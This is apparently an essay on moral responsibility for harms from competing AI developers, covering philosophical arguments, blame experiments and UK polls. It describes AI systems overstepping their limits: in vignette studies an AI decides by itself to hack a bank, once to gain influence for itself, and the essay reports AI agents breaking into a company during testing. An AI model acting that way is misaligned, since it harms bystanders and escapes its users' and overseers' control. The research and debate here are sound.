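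Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think neither better technology nor new liability rules would be enough. They favour "meaningful human control", which means designing the machine and the organisation around it so that the whole system responds to human reasons and capacities. They also have practical reasons for caring about culpability. People with a ready excuse have less incentive to be careful, and victims with no legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat.

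Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would think the driver callous if he shrugged and walked away. The parents can fairly ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them an answer. Kiener holds that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong. When a self-driving car kills somebody, the people who must answer may include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and the person in the car.

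Kiener's argument is about answering for a harm, a form of accountability that he separates from blame. It would help campaigners who want every company in a causal chain to explain itself and to keep the records needed to do so. It would not give them someone to blame, since the driver who gives a good answer receives everyone's sympathy.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that responsibility gaps can be welcome when every option wrongs somebody. Training a risky model does not seem to be such a choice, because the company could refrain, though it may reply that refraining would achieve nothing.

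### "If we don't, somebody else will"

Thompson calls this reply the "excuse from alternative cause". If it excuses the first company because a second would have done the same, it also excuses the second because a third would have, and so on until nobody is responsible. He concludes that the excuse fails, because somebody plainly did act.

He therefore changes the test for causing a harm. Suppose that two people, unknown to each other, each put a lethal dose of poison in the same cup. Each could say that the victim would have died anyway. On the revised test, each is a cause, because each dose would have been necessary for the death if the other had not been there. This test fits a disaster that has already happened, but a company deciding whether to withdraw from a race has to guess what its rivals will do.

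An example with invented numbers shows how much truth there can be in the excuse. Five companies are developing advanced AI, and each has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next ten years. The chances are independent, so an accident at one company doesn't change the chance of an accident at another. Each company has a 96 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the chance that all five avoid it is 0.96 to the fifth power, or about 81.5 per cent, and the total risk is about 18.5 per cent. Then one company quits.

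| What the other four companies do | Calculation | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (Before anyone quits: five companies at 4%) | 1 − 0.96⁵ | 18.5% |
| Relax a little, to 3.5% each | 1 − 0.965⁴ | 13.3% |
| Carry on as before, at 4% each | 1 − 0.96⁴ | 15.1% |
| Hurry a little, to 4.5% each | 1 − 0.955⁴ | 16.8% |
| Hurry more, to 5% each | 1 − 0.95⁴ | 18.5% |
| Hurry a great deal, to 6% each | 1 − 0.94⁴ | 21.9% |

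If the others carry on as before, quitting removes about 3.4 percentage points of risk, rather than 4, because another company might have caused a catastrophe anyway. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, that saves about 34,000 lives on average. If the others hurry a little, perhaps because they have hired the departing company's engineers and won its customers, the benefit falls by about half. If the risk from each of them rises to 5 per cent, the benefit disappears, and at 6 per cent each, leaving has made the world more dangerous.

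So the excuse can be true, but that depends on a prediction about rivals, made by a company that profits from it. The prediction could easily be wrong. Rivals might slow down if they faced less competition, in which case quitting would remove more risk than the company itself had contributed. Beliefs about rivals can also be hard to test. Amadori and colleagues describe advocates who think the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, and who present keeping the United States and its allies ahead as a competitive imperative. People who believe this will expect any rival to hurry.

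Instead of quitting, a company could stay in the market and halve its own risk to 2 per cent. That would bring the total down to 16.8 per cent if the others did not react, and they would have less reason to react because the company would have kept its customers. Thompson similarly argues that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could still have made the companies spend more on safety.

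The company's best defence is that it is safer than its rivals and that they would become more reckless if it left. In the example, a company with a 2 per cent risk and four rivals at 4 per cent produce a total risk of 16.8 per cent. If the company left and its rivals went to 5 per cent, the total would rise to 18.5 per cent. Such a company may be right to stay. However, each of the five can believe that it is the safest, and at most one can be right.

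Because the chances are independent, only one company's system would be at fault in about 92 per cent of catastrophes. Everyone would know whose system it was, and the company could say only that a rival's might have done the same later. But if the harm came from several systems interacting, as in the production web, it might be impossible to say what any one company had contributed.

### Small contributions and complicity

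Many philosophers think a person can share the blame for a harm even if her own contribution made little or no difference to it, but they disagree about why.

In a well-known example from Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a hundred armed bandits descend on a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week, some of the bandits feel guilty, so each instead takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers lose as much as before, but no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone's lunch. Glover thinks it absurd that the new method would make the theft innocent. He proposes that when it takes a hundred small acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of the harm.

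This argument answers companies that say their part was too small to matter, but it works less well against the excuse that someone else would have done the same. If the other bandits would have taken the extra beans as soon as one bandit went home, his taking part made no difference, so there is nothing to assign him a share of. Glover distinguished the two excuses and took the second more seriously. He looked for effects that people overlook, such as the example that a refusal sets for others. He doubted the principle, which he found in Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that evil may come into the world but not through me. Someone who follows it may care more about keeping his own hands clean than about the victims.

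Derek Parfit answered the replacement excuse more directly in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference to whether he died, but it would be ridiculous to say that nobody harmed him. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act on its own harms no one. In another example, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause agony. Parfit concludes that they are no better than torturers who work on one victim each.

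Suppose each of the five companies truthfully says that the risk would have been the same without it, but there would have been no risk if all five had stopped. On Parfit's view, they can be acting wrongly as members of the group that creates the danger, even if each one's participation makes no difference to the risk. He limits the group to those needed to explain the harm, so a company that makes only harmless translation software does not join it merely by being in the same industry. His view seems to me the best answer to a company that hurries because everybody else does. It is less convincing against a company that stays in the race to make it safer, since that company may be preventing some of the harm the group would otherwise do.

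Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) emphasizes what people intend. It discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no one crew made much difference to the destruction. Kutz argues that each airman was still accountable for it because he meant to do his part in a joint attack. On his view, people who intentionally take part in a wrong that others do are complicit in it, however little they add.

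The idea of complicity works well within an AI company but less well between companies. An engineer who knowingly helps to release a dangerous model is complicit even if a colleague could have replaced her the next day. An investor who pays for the work on the understanding that the company will cut its testing is perhaps complicit too. The airmen who bombed Dresden were carrying out one plan, whereas rival companies have separate plans and would welcome each other's failure. Kutz found harms such as pollution by millions of drivers harder to deal with for much the same reason. Complicity therefore gives campaigners a reason to accuse people inside the company whose system causes a disaster, but little reason to accuse its competitors of the same wrong.

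### Imposing a risk as a wrong in itself

Most of these arguments begin with a harm and ask who should share the blame, but some philosophers think a person can do wrong simply by exposing others to a serious risk without their consent. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still behaved badly. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that such a driver wrongs the people he endangers because he deprives them of safe options. Somebody who lays a trap on a footpath restricts the freedom of everyone who uses it, even if nobody steps in the trap.

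If this is right, a company that trains a system with a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe has already done something wrong, and campaigners can blame it before any catastrophe happens. The replacement excuse is also much weaker here. Suppose a man forces a stranger to play Russian roulette and explains that another man with a revolver was waiting to do the same. The stranger might have faced the same danger anyway, but he would still have a complaint against the man who forced him to play. Similarly, the company that quit in the example would no longer be endangering anybody, even if its rivals kept the total risk as high as before.

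The causal chain from decision to wrong is also short, because a board that approves a dangerous training run puts millions of people at risk from that day. This is close to what Keck and Sikkink recommend, except that nobody has been hurt, so a campaign on this basis has no victims to show the public. Legislators already treat imposing a risk as a wrong in offences such as dangerous driving, which do not require an injury.

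One philosophical objection is that a risk that never materialises is not itself a harm, as the philosopher of law Stephen Perry has argued. One can reply that a person may wrong someone without harming him, for example by opening his letters and putting them back. A more difficult objection is that everyone imposes risks on others without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and planes endanger people in the houses below. If imposing such risks were always wrong, most everyday activities would be wrong.

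So blame must depend partly on how large the risk is, who benefits, and who agreed to the rules. Motorists endanger one another at roughly equal rates, most people gain something from the roads, and elected legislatures set the speed limits. Defenders of AI companies can say that the public will gain too, for instance from new medicines. Their case is weakest on consent, because the people at risk include children and citizens of countries with no say over the companies. The size of the risk is harder to judge, because nobody can measure a 4 per cent chance of an event that has never happened, and an executive may sincerely believe the true figure is one in a million. Whether people can fairly blame him then depends on whether he had good reasons for his belief and whether he let anyone without a stake in the company check them.

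### Responsibility without a culprit

Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, thought people were too quick to look for somebody to blame. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Decent flats near her work are too expensive, and when she finds one further away, she cannot afford the deposit. The landlords and agents treat her politely and break no laws, but she and her children face homelessness. Young says Sandy suffers an injustice that no one in particular has committed. It comes from thousands of people pursuing ordinary aims within accepted rules, rather like the managers in the production web.

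For such cases, Young proposes a social connection model, in which people who contribute to an unjust process by taking part in it share a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking and doesn't imply guilt, and people can meet it only by acting together. Their duties depend on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and how easily they can organise. An AI company would have heavier duties than an office worker who uses its products, because it has far more power and earns far more money from them. Young still assigns ordinary blame to people who break rules or do deliberate harm, so her view would allow a campaign to condemn a company that hid its test results.

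She also had tactical reasons for avoiding blame. Accused people become defensive and start arguing about who is guiltier, while everyone else feels excused. This may well be true of AI companies, where some staff worry about the same dangers as the campaigners.

But a campaign that follows Young strictly has nobody to accuse, so it can't draw on the anger that a culprit attracts. Martha Nussbaum raised a related objection in her foreword to Young's book, arguing that people who have a duty to change something and do nothing for years are guilty of having done nothing. Otherwise, they would always have a duty to act in the future but could never be blamed for having neglected it.

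Nussbaum's objection suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Campaigners could first tell named companies and officials what they have a duty to do, without accusing them of anything, and then blame those who refuse. Young's favourite example, the campaign against sweatshops, comes close to this. Campaigners pressed clothing brands and universities to improve the factories where workers suffered, because these buyers had enough influence to do so even though they did not own the factories.

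### Blaming a company or a state as a whole

Newspapers and campaigners often blame companies and governments, but philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can itself be guilty, in addition to its members. According to Philip Pettit, it can if it faces a choice between right and wrong, has the means to understand the choice, and controls what it does. Unlike a crowd, a company with a board, a safety team and a procedure for approving new models seems to meet these conditions.

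Pettit also thinks that an organisation can sometimes be responsible when none of its members is. He calls this the "problem of no hands", according to Braham and van Hees's *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009). In an invented example, three directors must decide whether to release a model, and company policy allows release only if the tests were adequate, the safeguards will hold, and the public benefits are large. To be thorough, they vote on each question separately.

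| | Tests adequate? | Safeguards will hold? | Benefits large? | Own view on release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Policy allows release |

The company releases a model that every director thought it should withhold. If the model then does great harm, each can truthfully say that she was against releasing it. Braham and van Hees think philosophers have been too quick to conclude from such cases that no individual is responsible. One can certainly resist that conclusion here, because all three directors could see the result of the votes before the release, and any of them could have asked for a final vote on the decision itself. Whoever chose the procedure might also have foreseen the problem.

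Thompson doubts that it matters much in practice whether organisations are moral agents. A court can fine a company, and the public can condemn it, without settling the question. Either way, the consequences fall on people, including shareholders and employees who had nothing to do with the decision. He does not object to blaming organisations as long as people also look for the individuals responsible.

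States also meet Pettit's conditions, at least on paper, since they have governments, ministries that gather evidence, and ways of making decisions. But far more people belong to a state, and few of them chose to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a long dispute about whether blaming a group for what a few members did is unjust to the rest. If campaigners say that "China" or "America" is racing recklessly, they accuse hundreds of millions of people who had no say in it, and probably annoy many whom they hope to persuade. Naming the ministry that paid for a data centre, or the officials who rejected a safety rule, is fairer and gives the campaign a clearer target.

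Unlike a company, an industry has no board and cannot decide anything, but the AI industry as a whole may still be to blame for racing. Virginia Held (1970) argued that even strangers can be jointly to blame if they fail to organise themselves when they obviously should. Her example was passengers who sit and watch one of their number kill another when together they could stop it. Frontier companies have much less excuse than the passengers, since there are only a few of them and they know one another well. Competition law may restrict what they can agree in private, but it does not stop them from asking legislators for a limit that would bind them all. A company that says it would stop if its rivals did should welcome such a limit, and if it lobbies against one, it can no longer claim that its rivals left it no choice.

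## Experiments on how people assign blame

Philosophers can argue that each of five companies deserves blame for a danger, but a campaign also needs ordinary people to agree. Psychologists and economists use two main kinds of experiment to study how people assign blame. In one, volunteers play a game for real money and can pay to punish one another. In the other, they read an invented story and rate how much blame each character deserves. People in these experiments readily blame a developer for what its AI system did. But they are more lenient toward someone who leaves the final choice to others, and they hardly punish a gamble that turns out well, which is a problem for anyone campaigning before a disaster.

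### Naming the wrongdoer

Keck and Sikkink's advice to accuse identifiable people makes most sense if people get angrier at a wrongdoer they can single out. Small and Loewenstein's *The Devil You Know* (2005) tested this with a game. Each player could put money into a common fund, which benefited everyone, or keep it and profit from what others put in. Players who had contributed could then spend some of their own money to reduce the payout of someone who had not. Some faced an identified wrongdoer and others an unidentified one, although the identification revealed nothing meaningful about him. Players punished the identified wrongdoer more, and the anger they reported statistically explained the difference.

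Later experiments often found that people want to punish identified offenders less than unidentified ones. Blanke and Twardawski's *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment* describes several. Baron and Ritov expected in 2009 that people would want to punish identified offenders more, but their participants wanted to punish them less. Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues found the same in 2017 for minor offences such as littering. In a 2019 experiment on accusations of sexual harassment, readers thought better of an identified offender and were less supportive of disciplinary action or criminal charges.

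Blanke and Twardawski suspect that the difference depends on who is punishing. In their account, victims think mainly about the harm and get angrier when they have somebody to be angry with, while onlookers think more about why the offender acted and may sympathise if they know who he is. The players in Small and Loewenstein's game were victims, because they had lost money to the wrongdoer. In a 2011 study by Tehila Kogut, people who imagined themselves as the victim wanted harsher punishment for an identified offender, while people with no assigned point of view wanted milder punishment. Blanke and Twardawski planned an experiment to compare victims and onlookers directly. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews study plans before researchers collect data, accepted the plan in 2024, when their explanation was still a hypothesis.

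Some identifying details may make no difference. In one experiment in *Of facts and faces*, a 2025 conference abstract, giving onlookers the offender's name and a personal fact about him did not change their decisions. The related belief that people are more generous to an identified victim is also in doubt. Feldman, who reviewed Blanke and Twardawski's plan, pointed to a 2023 reanalysis in which Maier and colleagues found an average effect of practically zero (a correlation of 0.002). They also failed to replicate one of the best-known experiments on this effect.

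Most people an AI campaign addresses are onlookers, since no catastrophe has happened to them. A profile of a chief executive that includes his photograph and describes his childhood could therefore make readers more lenient. People might react more as victims do if campaigners persuaded them that a company was already wronging them by putting them at risk, but these studies included nobody who had been put at risk without being harmed. The experiments also compare one person with another, so they do not show whether campaigners should accuse a named company or "the AI industry".

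### Leaving the choice to somebody else

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied what happens when a person hands an unpleasant decision to someone else. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points, worth three Swiss francs apiece. One student, the chooser, could split the points equally, or give nine each to herself and a second player and one each to the two receivers. In the main version, with 144 students, she could also leave the decision to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the receivers, picked at random, could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

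When the chooser picked the unfair split herself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from her. When she delegated the decision and the second player picked the unfair split, they took 1.31 points from her and 3.96 from him. Choosers seem to have expected this, since about 56 per cent delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17 per cent when they could not. Bartling and Fischbacher also had 96 other students play ten rounds to see whether receivers would catch on. The receivers did not, and choosers delegated more often as the rounds went by.

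In another version, the chooser could let a computerised die decide, with a 40 per cent chance of the unfair split. When the die produced that split, receivers took 2.98 points from her, compared with 4.64 when she chose it herself. Using the die shifted some of the blame away from her, but much less than delegating to a person did. An AI system probably falls somewhere between a die and a person, so a company whose system makes a harmful choice may escape some blame, but not as much as if an employee had made the choice.

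In a follow-up experiment, Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that choosers could shift blame even to somebody who had only unfair options to pick from. Receivers punished this intermediary more than when the chooser decided directly. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame*, had a spokesperson announce some of the decisions, and receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more heavily for unfair splits announced by the spokesperson. An AI company might therefore shift some blame by letting an outside committee approve its releases, but attract more by sending a spokesperson to defend them.

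Bartling and Fischbacher proposed that people blame each player in proportion to how much that player's choice raised the chance of the bad outcome. This rule predicted punishments better than rules based on the players' intentions or on the inequality of the result. It is close to the replacement excuse, because a company whose withdrawal would change nothing has not raised the chance of a catastrophe.

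But receivers punished choosers more heavily than the rule implies. In the main version, 39 per cent of groups ended up with the unfair split. Once a chooser had delegated, the chance of that split was 40 per cent, so delegating raised it by only about one percentage point. The second player raised it from 40 per cent to certainty by choosing the unfair split. If receivers had guessed these figures correctly, the rule would have given the chooser about 2 per cent of the responsibility, but she received about a quarter of the punishment the two shared. One likely reason is that she could have guaranteed a fair split and did not. An AI company that withdraws from a race cannot guarantee anybody's safety, so people may be more willing to accept its excuse.

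### Sharing the choice and sharing the blame

The replacement excuse can also weaken people's restraint before anyone has blamed them. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech offered people money if they agreed to the killing of mice. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one member agreed, eight mice died. More people agreed in the groups than alone. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment about charity.

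Refusing seems pointless in such a group. If each of the other seven members has a 40 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.6⁷, or about 3 per cent. A member who refuses therefore gives up the money and almost certainly saves no mice. Five AI companies that each expect the others to continue are in a similar position, except that they can talk to one another, which the group members could not do before deciding.

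Onlookers may also be less willing to punish groups than individuals. In the first experiment in *Why we sometimes punish the innocent*, participants supported punishment most strongly for a single wrongdoer, less for a group that seemed to form a unit, and least for one that did not. The comparison between individuals and groups is imperfect, because the individual acted alone whereas two members of each group had done wrong. The comparison between the two kinds of group, which avoids this problem, suggests that people would be readier to punish one company than "the AI industry". It also suggests that campaigners who want to accuse several companies at once should show what they do together, such as lobbying through the same trade association.

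The number of victims may also matter. In *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, participants judged a harm to be milder and less immoral when it fell on several people than when it fell on one. The harm in one of the experiments was only false feedback on a test, so applying the result to a disaster with thousands of deaths is a guess.

### Blaming an AI, its user and its developer

People tend to blame the person who carries out a crime more than the person who instigates it. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants read about a killing and judged the killer to be more of a cause, more blameworthy and more deserving of severe punishment than the instigator. The killer, however, could have refused. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how people attribute causality when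 an AI system carries out the harm.

About 690 people in Britain and the United States, recruited through an online panel, took part in five studies that used versions of one story. A man called Henry Brown uses a popular AI system, which hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants scored each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen what happened. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

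In the first study, Brown asks the system only to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to rob the bank. The 50 participants gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and Brown 45. The effect size was 0.66, meaning the average gap was about two-thirds as large as the spread in individual participants' gaps. For causality, the AI averaged 80 and Brown 42. In explaining their scores, participants most often mentioned what each party had intended or could have foreseen.

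Carro and Lagnado then varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Brown orders it to break into accounts at the bank. In another, he again asks only for money. In a third, he merely tells the system about his political ambitions, and it concludes that money would increase its own influence and sets out to get some. The table gives the average blame scores from this study and from a later one that added the system's developer.

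| What happens in the story | User | AI | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | – |
| User asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | – |
| User orders the hack, after the developer ignored a test result to beat competitors | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money and the AI chooses to hack, after the developer tested inadequately | 36 | 68 | 82 |

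People blamed the user far more when he ordered the crime, even though the AI carried it out. When the AI chose the means, they blamed it more than the user. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. The user's score of 49 in the third row is surprisingly high, given that he had only talked about his ambitions.

The developer's scores matter most to campaigners. In the fourth row, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors to market. In the fifth row, the developer failed to run tests that might have predicted the problem. Participants blamed the developer about equally in the two stories, although they thought the developer with the test results was better able to foresee the harm (81 against 62). In the fifth row, they blamed the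 developer significantly more than the AI that had chosen to rob the bank. So a company may not be able to avoid blame by remaining ignorant of the danger.

The fourth row is also the only one that mentions competition, and the developer still scored 78. This is weak evidence that people reject a race as an excuse, because the story presents competition as a motive for carelessness, and the developer never says that a rival was about to release something just as dangerous. The stories also differ in what the user did, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of competition.

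Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a developer lowered people's judgements of the user but not of the AI. When the AI chose the hack, the user's blame fell from 50 to 36 and his causality score from 51 to 38, while the AI's blame fell from 74 to 68 and none of its scores changed significantly. The evidence for this contrast is rather weak. It comes from comparing people in different studies, and both falls in the user's scores only just reached statistical significance. A direct test found no significant difference between the developer's effect on the user and on the AI for causality, blame or foreseeability. When the user ordered the hack, his blame did not fall at all.

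A clearer result is that adding a developer increased the total blame. In the version where the AI chose the hack, the average scores for the user and the AI add up to 123. With the developer included, the three scores add up to 187. Participants rated each party on a separate scale and could give everyone 100, whereas Bartling and Fischbacher's receivers had only seven points to hand out. People asked to condemn several companies in a campaign are more like Carro and Lagnado's participants, because condemning one company doesn't stop them from condemning another. A prosecutor or regulator with a small budget is more like a receiver, because pursuing one company leaves less money for pursuing another.

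How a story describes the machine also affects blame. In the last study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and a tool, which carried it out. When the AI chose the hack, the user's blame score was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single system. The study did not include a developer, so it is unclear whether technical detail would also reduce a company's blame. It might, if the detail made people think of the machine as more independent, or it might increase that blame by reminding them that somebody had put the parts together.

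Carro and Lagnado also had the AI and the human swap roles. When the AI suggested making money and Brown chose to rob the bank, participants rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice. They rated the AI's blame for giving the vague instruction at 26, about half of Brown's rating for doing so. So people blamed an AI less than a human in the same position, though they still blamed it a good deal.

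Other experiments have given mixed results, according to Carro and Lagnado's review. In two studies of self-driving vehicles, people blamed the system more than the human, but in a story about farming, they blamed a robot less than a person or a company that made the same decision. In a 2024 study, Minjoo Joo found that people who saw an AI as having a mind blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable. If this holds for developers too, campaigners who describe future AI as a scheming mind may shift some blame away from the companies building it.

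Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because people kept blaming humans even when the AI had acted independently. But Matthias argued that blaming humans in such cases would be unjust, and people can blame someone unjustly. The paper also has some errors. The group sizes in the second study add up to 162, although the researchers recruited 159 people, and the main text on the developer study includes a results paragraph from a different study. The developer study's scores in the table above match those in the paper's appendix.

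### Blame before the harm

In all of Carro and Lagnado's stories, investigators have already confirmed what happened and who did what. A campaign against dangerous AI has to ask people to blame companies for something that has not happened and may never happen. Bartling and Fischbacher's results suggest that this is a serious disadvantage. When a chooser let a die decide the split, receivers took 2.98 points from her if the result was unfair and only 0.56 if it was fair. They punished her about five times as heavily for the same gamble when she was unlucky.

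Many philosophers would say that her conduct was equally bad either way. People who react like these receivers would be slow to condemn a company that had trained several risky models without a disaster, and might even treat its record as evidence that the risk had been small. However, the receivers knew that the danger had passed. People who learn that a company is risking their lives may be less forgiving while the outcome is still unknown.

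None of the experiments described here involves several AI developers in a race, and none asks people to assign blame to a government for failing to stop one. Carro and Lagnado suggest that future studies could include governmental organisations. Their stories also include an obvious lapse by the developer, whereas in the production web each company makes choices that look reasonable at the time.

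An experiment closer to the campaigners' problem could use six versions of one story. In three, AI systems have killed thousands of people. In the other three, independent experts put the chance of such a disaster at 4 per cent over the next ten years. Each set of three would include one version with a single company, one with five companies whose systems might cause the disaster by interacting, and one with the same five companies, each saying that a rival would go ahead if it stopped. The total risk should be the same in all three, or participants might react to the size of the danger instead of the number of companies.

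After reading one version, participants would rate how much blame they assign to each company, the industry as a whole, the AI systems and the government that had decided not to regulate them. Because they give up nothing by rating blame, they would also receive a small bonus and choose how much of it to donate to a group campaigning for a legal limit on such systems. This would show whether their blame led to support for a new norm.

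The study would need far more people than Carro and Lagnado's, which had at most about 80 in each version. Their blame scores typically had a standard deviation of around 30 points, so groups of 80 are large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 13 points. Researchers would need about 390 people per version, or roughly 2,350 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point difference between two versions. Testing whether the replacement excuse works better before a disaster than after one would take about twice as many people, because it means comparing two uncertain differences.

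If participants blamed each of the five companies almost as much as the single one, campaigners could reasonably accuse all five together. If participants blamed each of the five much less, campaigners might do better to focus on one company and one decision, as Keck and Sikkink would probably advise, even though its rivals behaved in much the same way.

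## Polls, expert ratings and message tests

By the summer of 2026, pollsters could ask about real cases of AI systems breaking into somebody's computers, instead of hypothetical ones. These break-ins happened while developers were testing the systems. In the most notorious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, the polling company YouGov asked the British public who bore the most responsibility for incidents like these.

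### Whom the public picks

Fifty-six per cent chose the company that had built and deployed the system, 14 per cent the individual researchers or engineers, 8 per cent government or regulators, and 7 per cent the company that had suffered the breach. Another 14 per cent did not know. Excluding them, about two-thirds chose the developer. The developer's share hardly varied with age, although over-65s were more likely than younger people to choose the researchers or engineers (21 per cent, against 10 to 14 per cent).

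These answers add up to 99 per cent, so either YouGov did not offer "the AI itself" or "the AI industry" as choices, or almost nobody picked them. It seems more likely that YouGov did not offer them, because Carro and Lagnado's participants put considerable blame on the machine when they could. They blamed a careless developer more, so the company might still have come first with those choices included, but probably by a smaller margin.

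YouGov's summary gives no sample size. If it surveyed about 2,000 people, as national polls often do, the sampling error would be roughly two points either way. That would be far too small to erase the developer's lead, but it would leave unclear whether government or the breached company ranks higher.

The phrase "built and deployed" also made the question easier than it will often be, because in these incidents one company did both. When a bank runs its customer service on another firm's model and the model leaks account details, the builder and the deployer are different companies. The poll did not measure how people would divide the blame between them.

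YouGov then asked what rules people wanted. About 64 per cent thought companies should be legally liable for damage their AI systems cause, and 61 per cent wanted stricter government regulation of testing. Independent audits before deployment had 42 per cent support, and self-regulation by the industry had 24 per cent. Few people held the government mainly responsible for the incidents, but most wanted it to do something about them. A campaign can therefore blame a company and ask a minister to act, and most of the public will not find this inconsistent.

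### What experts mean by responsibility

Experts assigned governments more responsibility, but they were answering a different question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts considered 24 risks, from fraud to AI-designed weapons, and for each one rated seven kinds of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

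Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, rated as a single group, received 4 or 5 on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 or 3, although the experts thought them among the most vulnerable. One expert compared AI developers to social media platforms, saying that individuals are responsible for sharing false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene. Another thought that governments were even more responsible than companies, because protecting the public is ultimately their job.

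The expert ratings collected by Saeri and colleagues measure responsibility for addressing each risk, not blame for causing it. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation (who should lead the effort), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). Only causal influence is close to blame, and since each expert gave one number for the mixture, nobody can tell how much it counted. The study is good evidence that experts expect developers and governments to act, but it provides little evidence about whom they would condemn if a disaster happened.

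The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked "competitive dynamics", meaning competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, among the five most severe risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, where a catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. The estimate fell to about 7 per cent if companies and governments made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. These numbers are rough. The experts had volunteered for the panel, and they may have imagined quite different policies because the survey deliberately left "pragmatic efforts" vague. But the drop of more than half suggests the experts did not see the race as beyond human control.

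Saeri and colleagues describe the race as a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down to make its system safer bears the burden alone while everyone benefits. They conclude that developers have "structural reasons not to act" on their responsibility unless an outsider makes them. The companies still have a duty on this account, though the race explains why they will probably fail in it. This is close to Young's view of people caught up in an unjust process, except that the experts single out two kinds of actor instead of spreading the duty among everyone who takes part.

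People inside the industry seem to find it harder than the public does to decide who is responsible. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They identified four things that people struggle with when they try to make sense of AI, one of which was deciding who is responsible for its effects on society. They also found a dispute about whether engineers design AI systems from the top down or whether the systems' abilities emerge from scale. I infer that someone who holds the second view may find it more natural to say that nobody chose what a system does. A member of the public can choose "the company" in a poll without settling that dispute.

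### Messages that name somebody

Two research groups have used dial tests to study which arguments about AI persuade people. In a dial test, participants continuously adjust a dial or slider as they listen to a message to show how persuasive they find it.

Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass* combines focus groups, a survey of British adults from December 2025 and dial tests of five policy messages. The highest-scoring messages all named a specific actor, described a tangible consequence and proposed a clear remedy. Hopeful messages that named nobody did well while people were listening, but people liked them much less on reflection, and supporters of different parties disagreed about them. These results are roughly what Keck and Sikkink would have predicted. With only five messages, it is difficult to tell which of these features mattered, and the top messages may have won because of their remedies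 rather than because they named an actor. The messages also concerned everyday policy, such as copyright and protection for workers, so the results may not apply to messages about catastrophe.

The same survey suggests that many British people already see the rich and corporations as the villains of AI. Some 68 per cent thought AI would mainly benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations", while 10 per cent thought it would benefit the working or middle class. Describing regulation as a way to rein in billionaires' power over technology appealed to supporters of both the Greens and Reform UK, a party of the populist right. According to Diffusion.Au, no other frame it tested did so. A campaign against dangerous AI could draw on this anger, but it would be accusing billionaires of greed, and the danger of a model doesn't depend on how rich its developer is.

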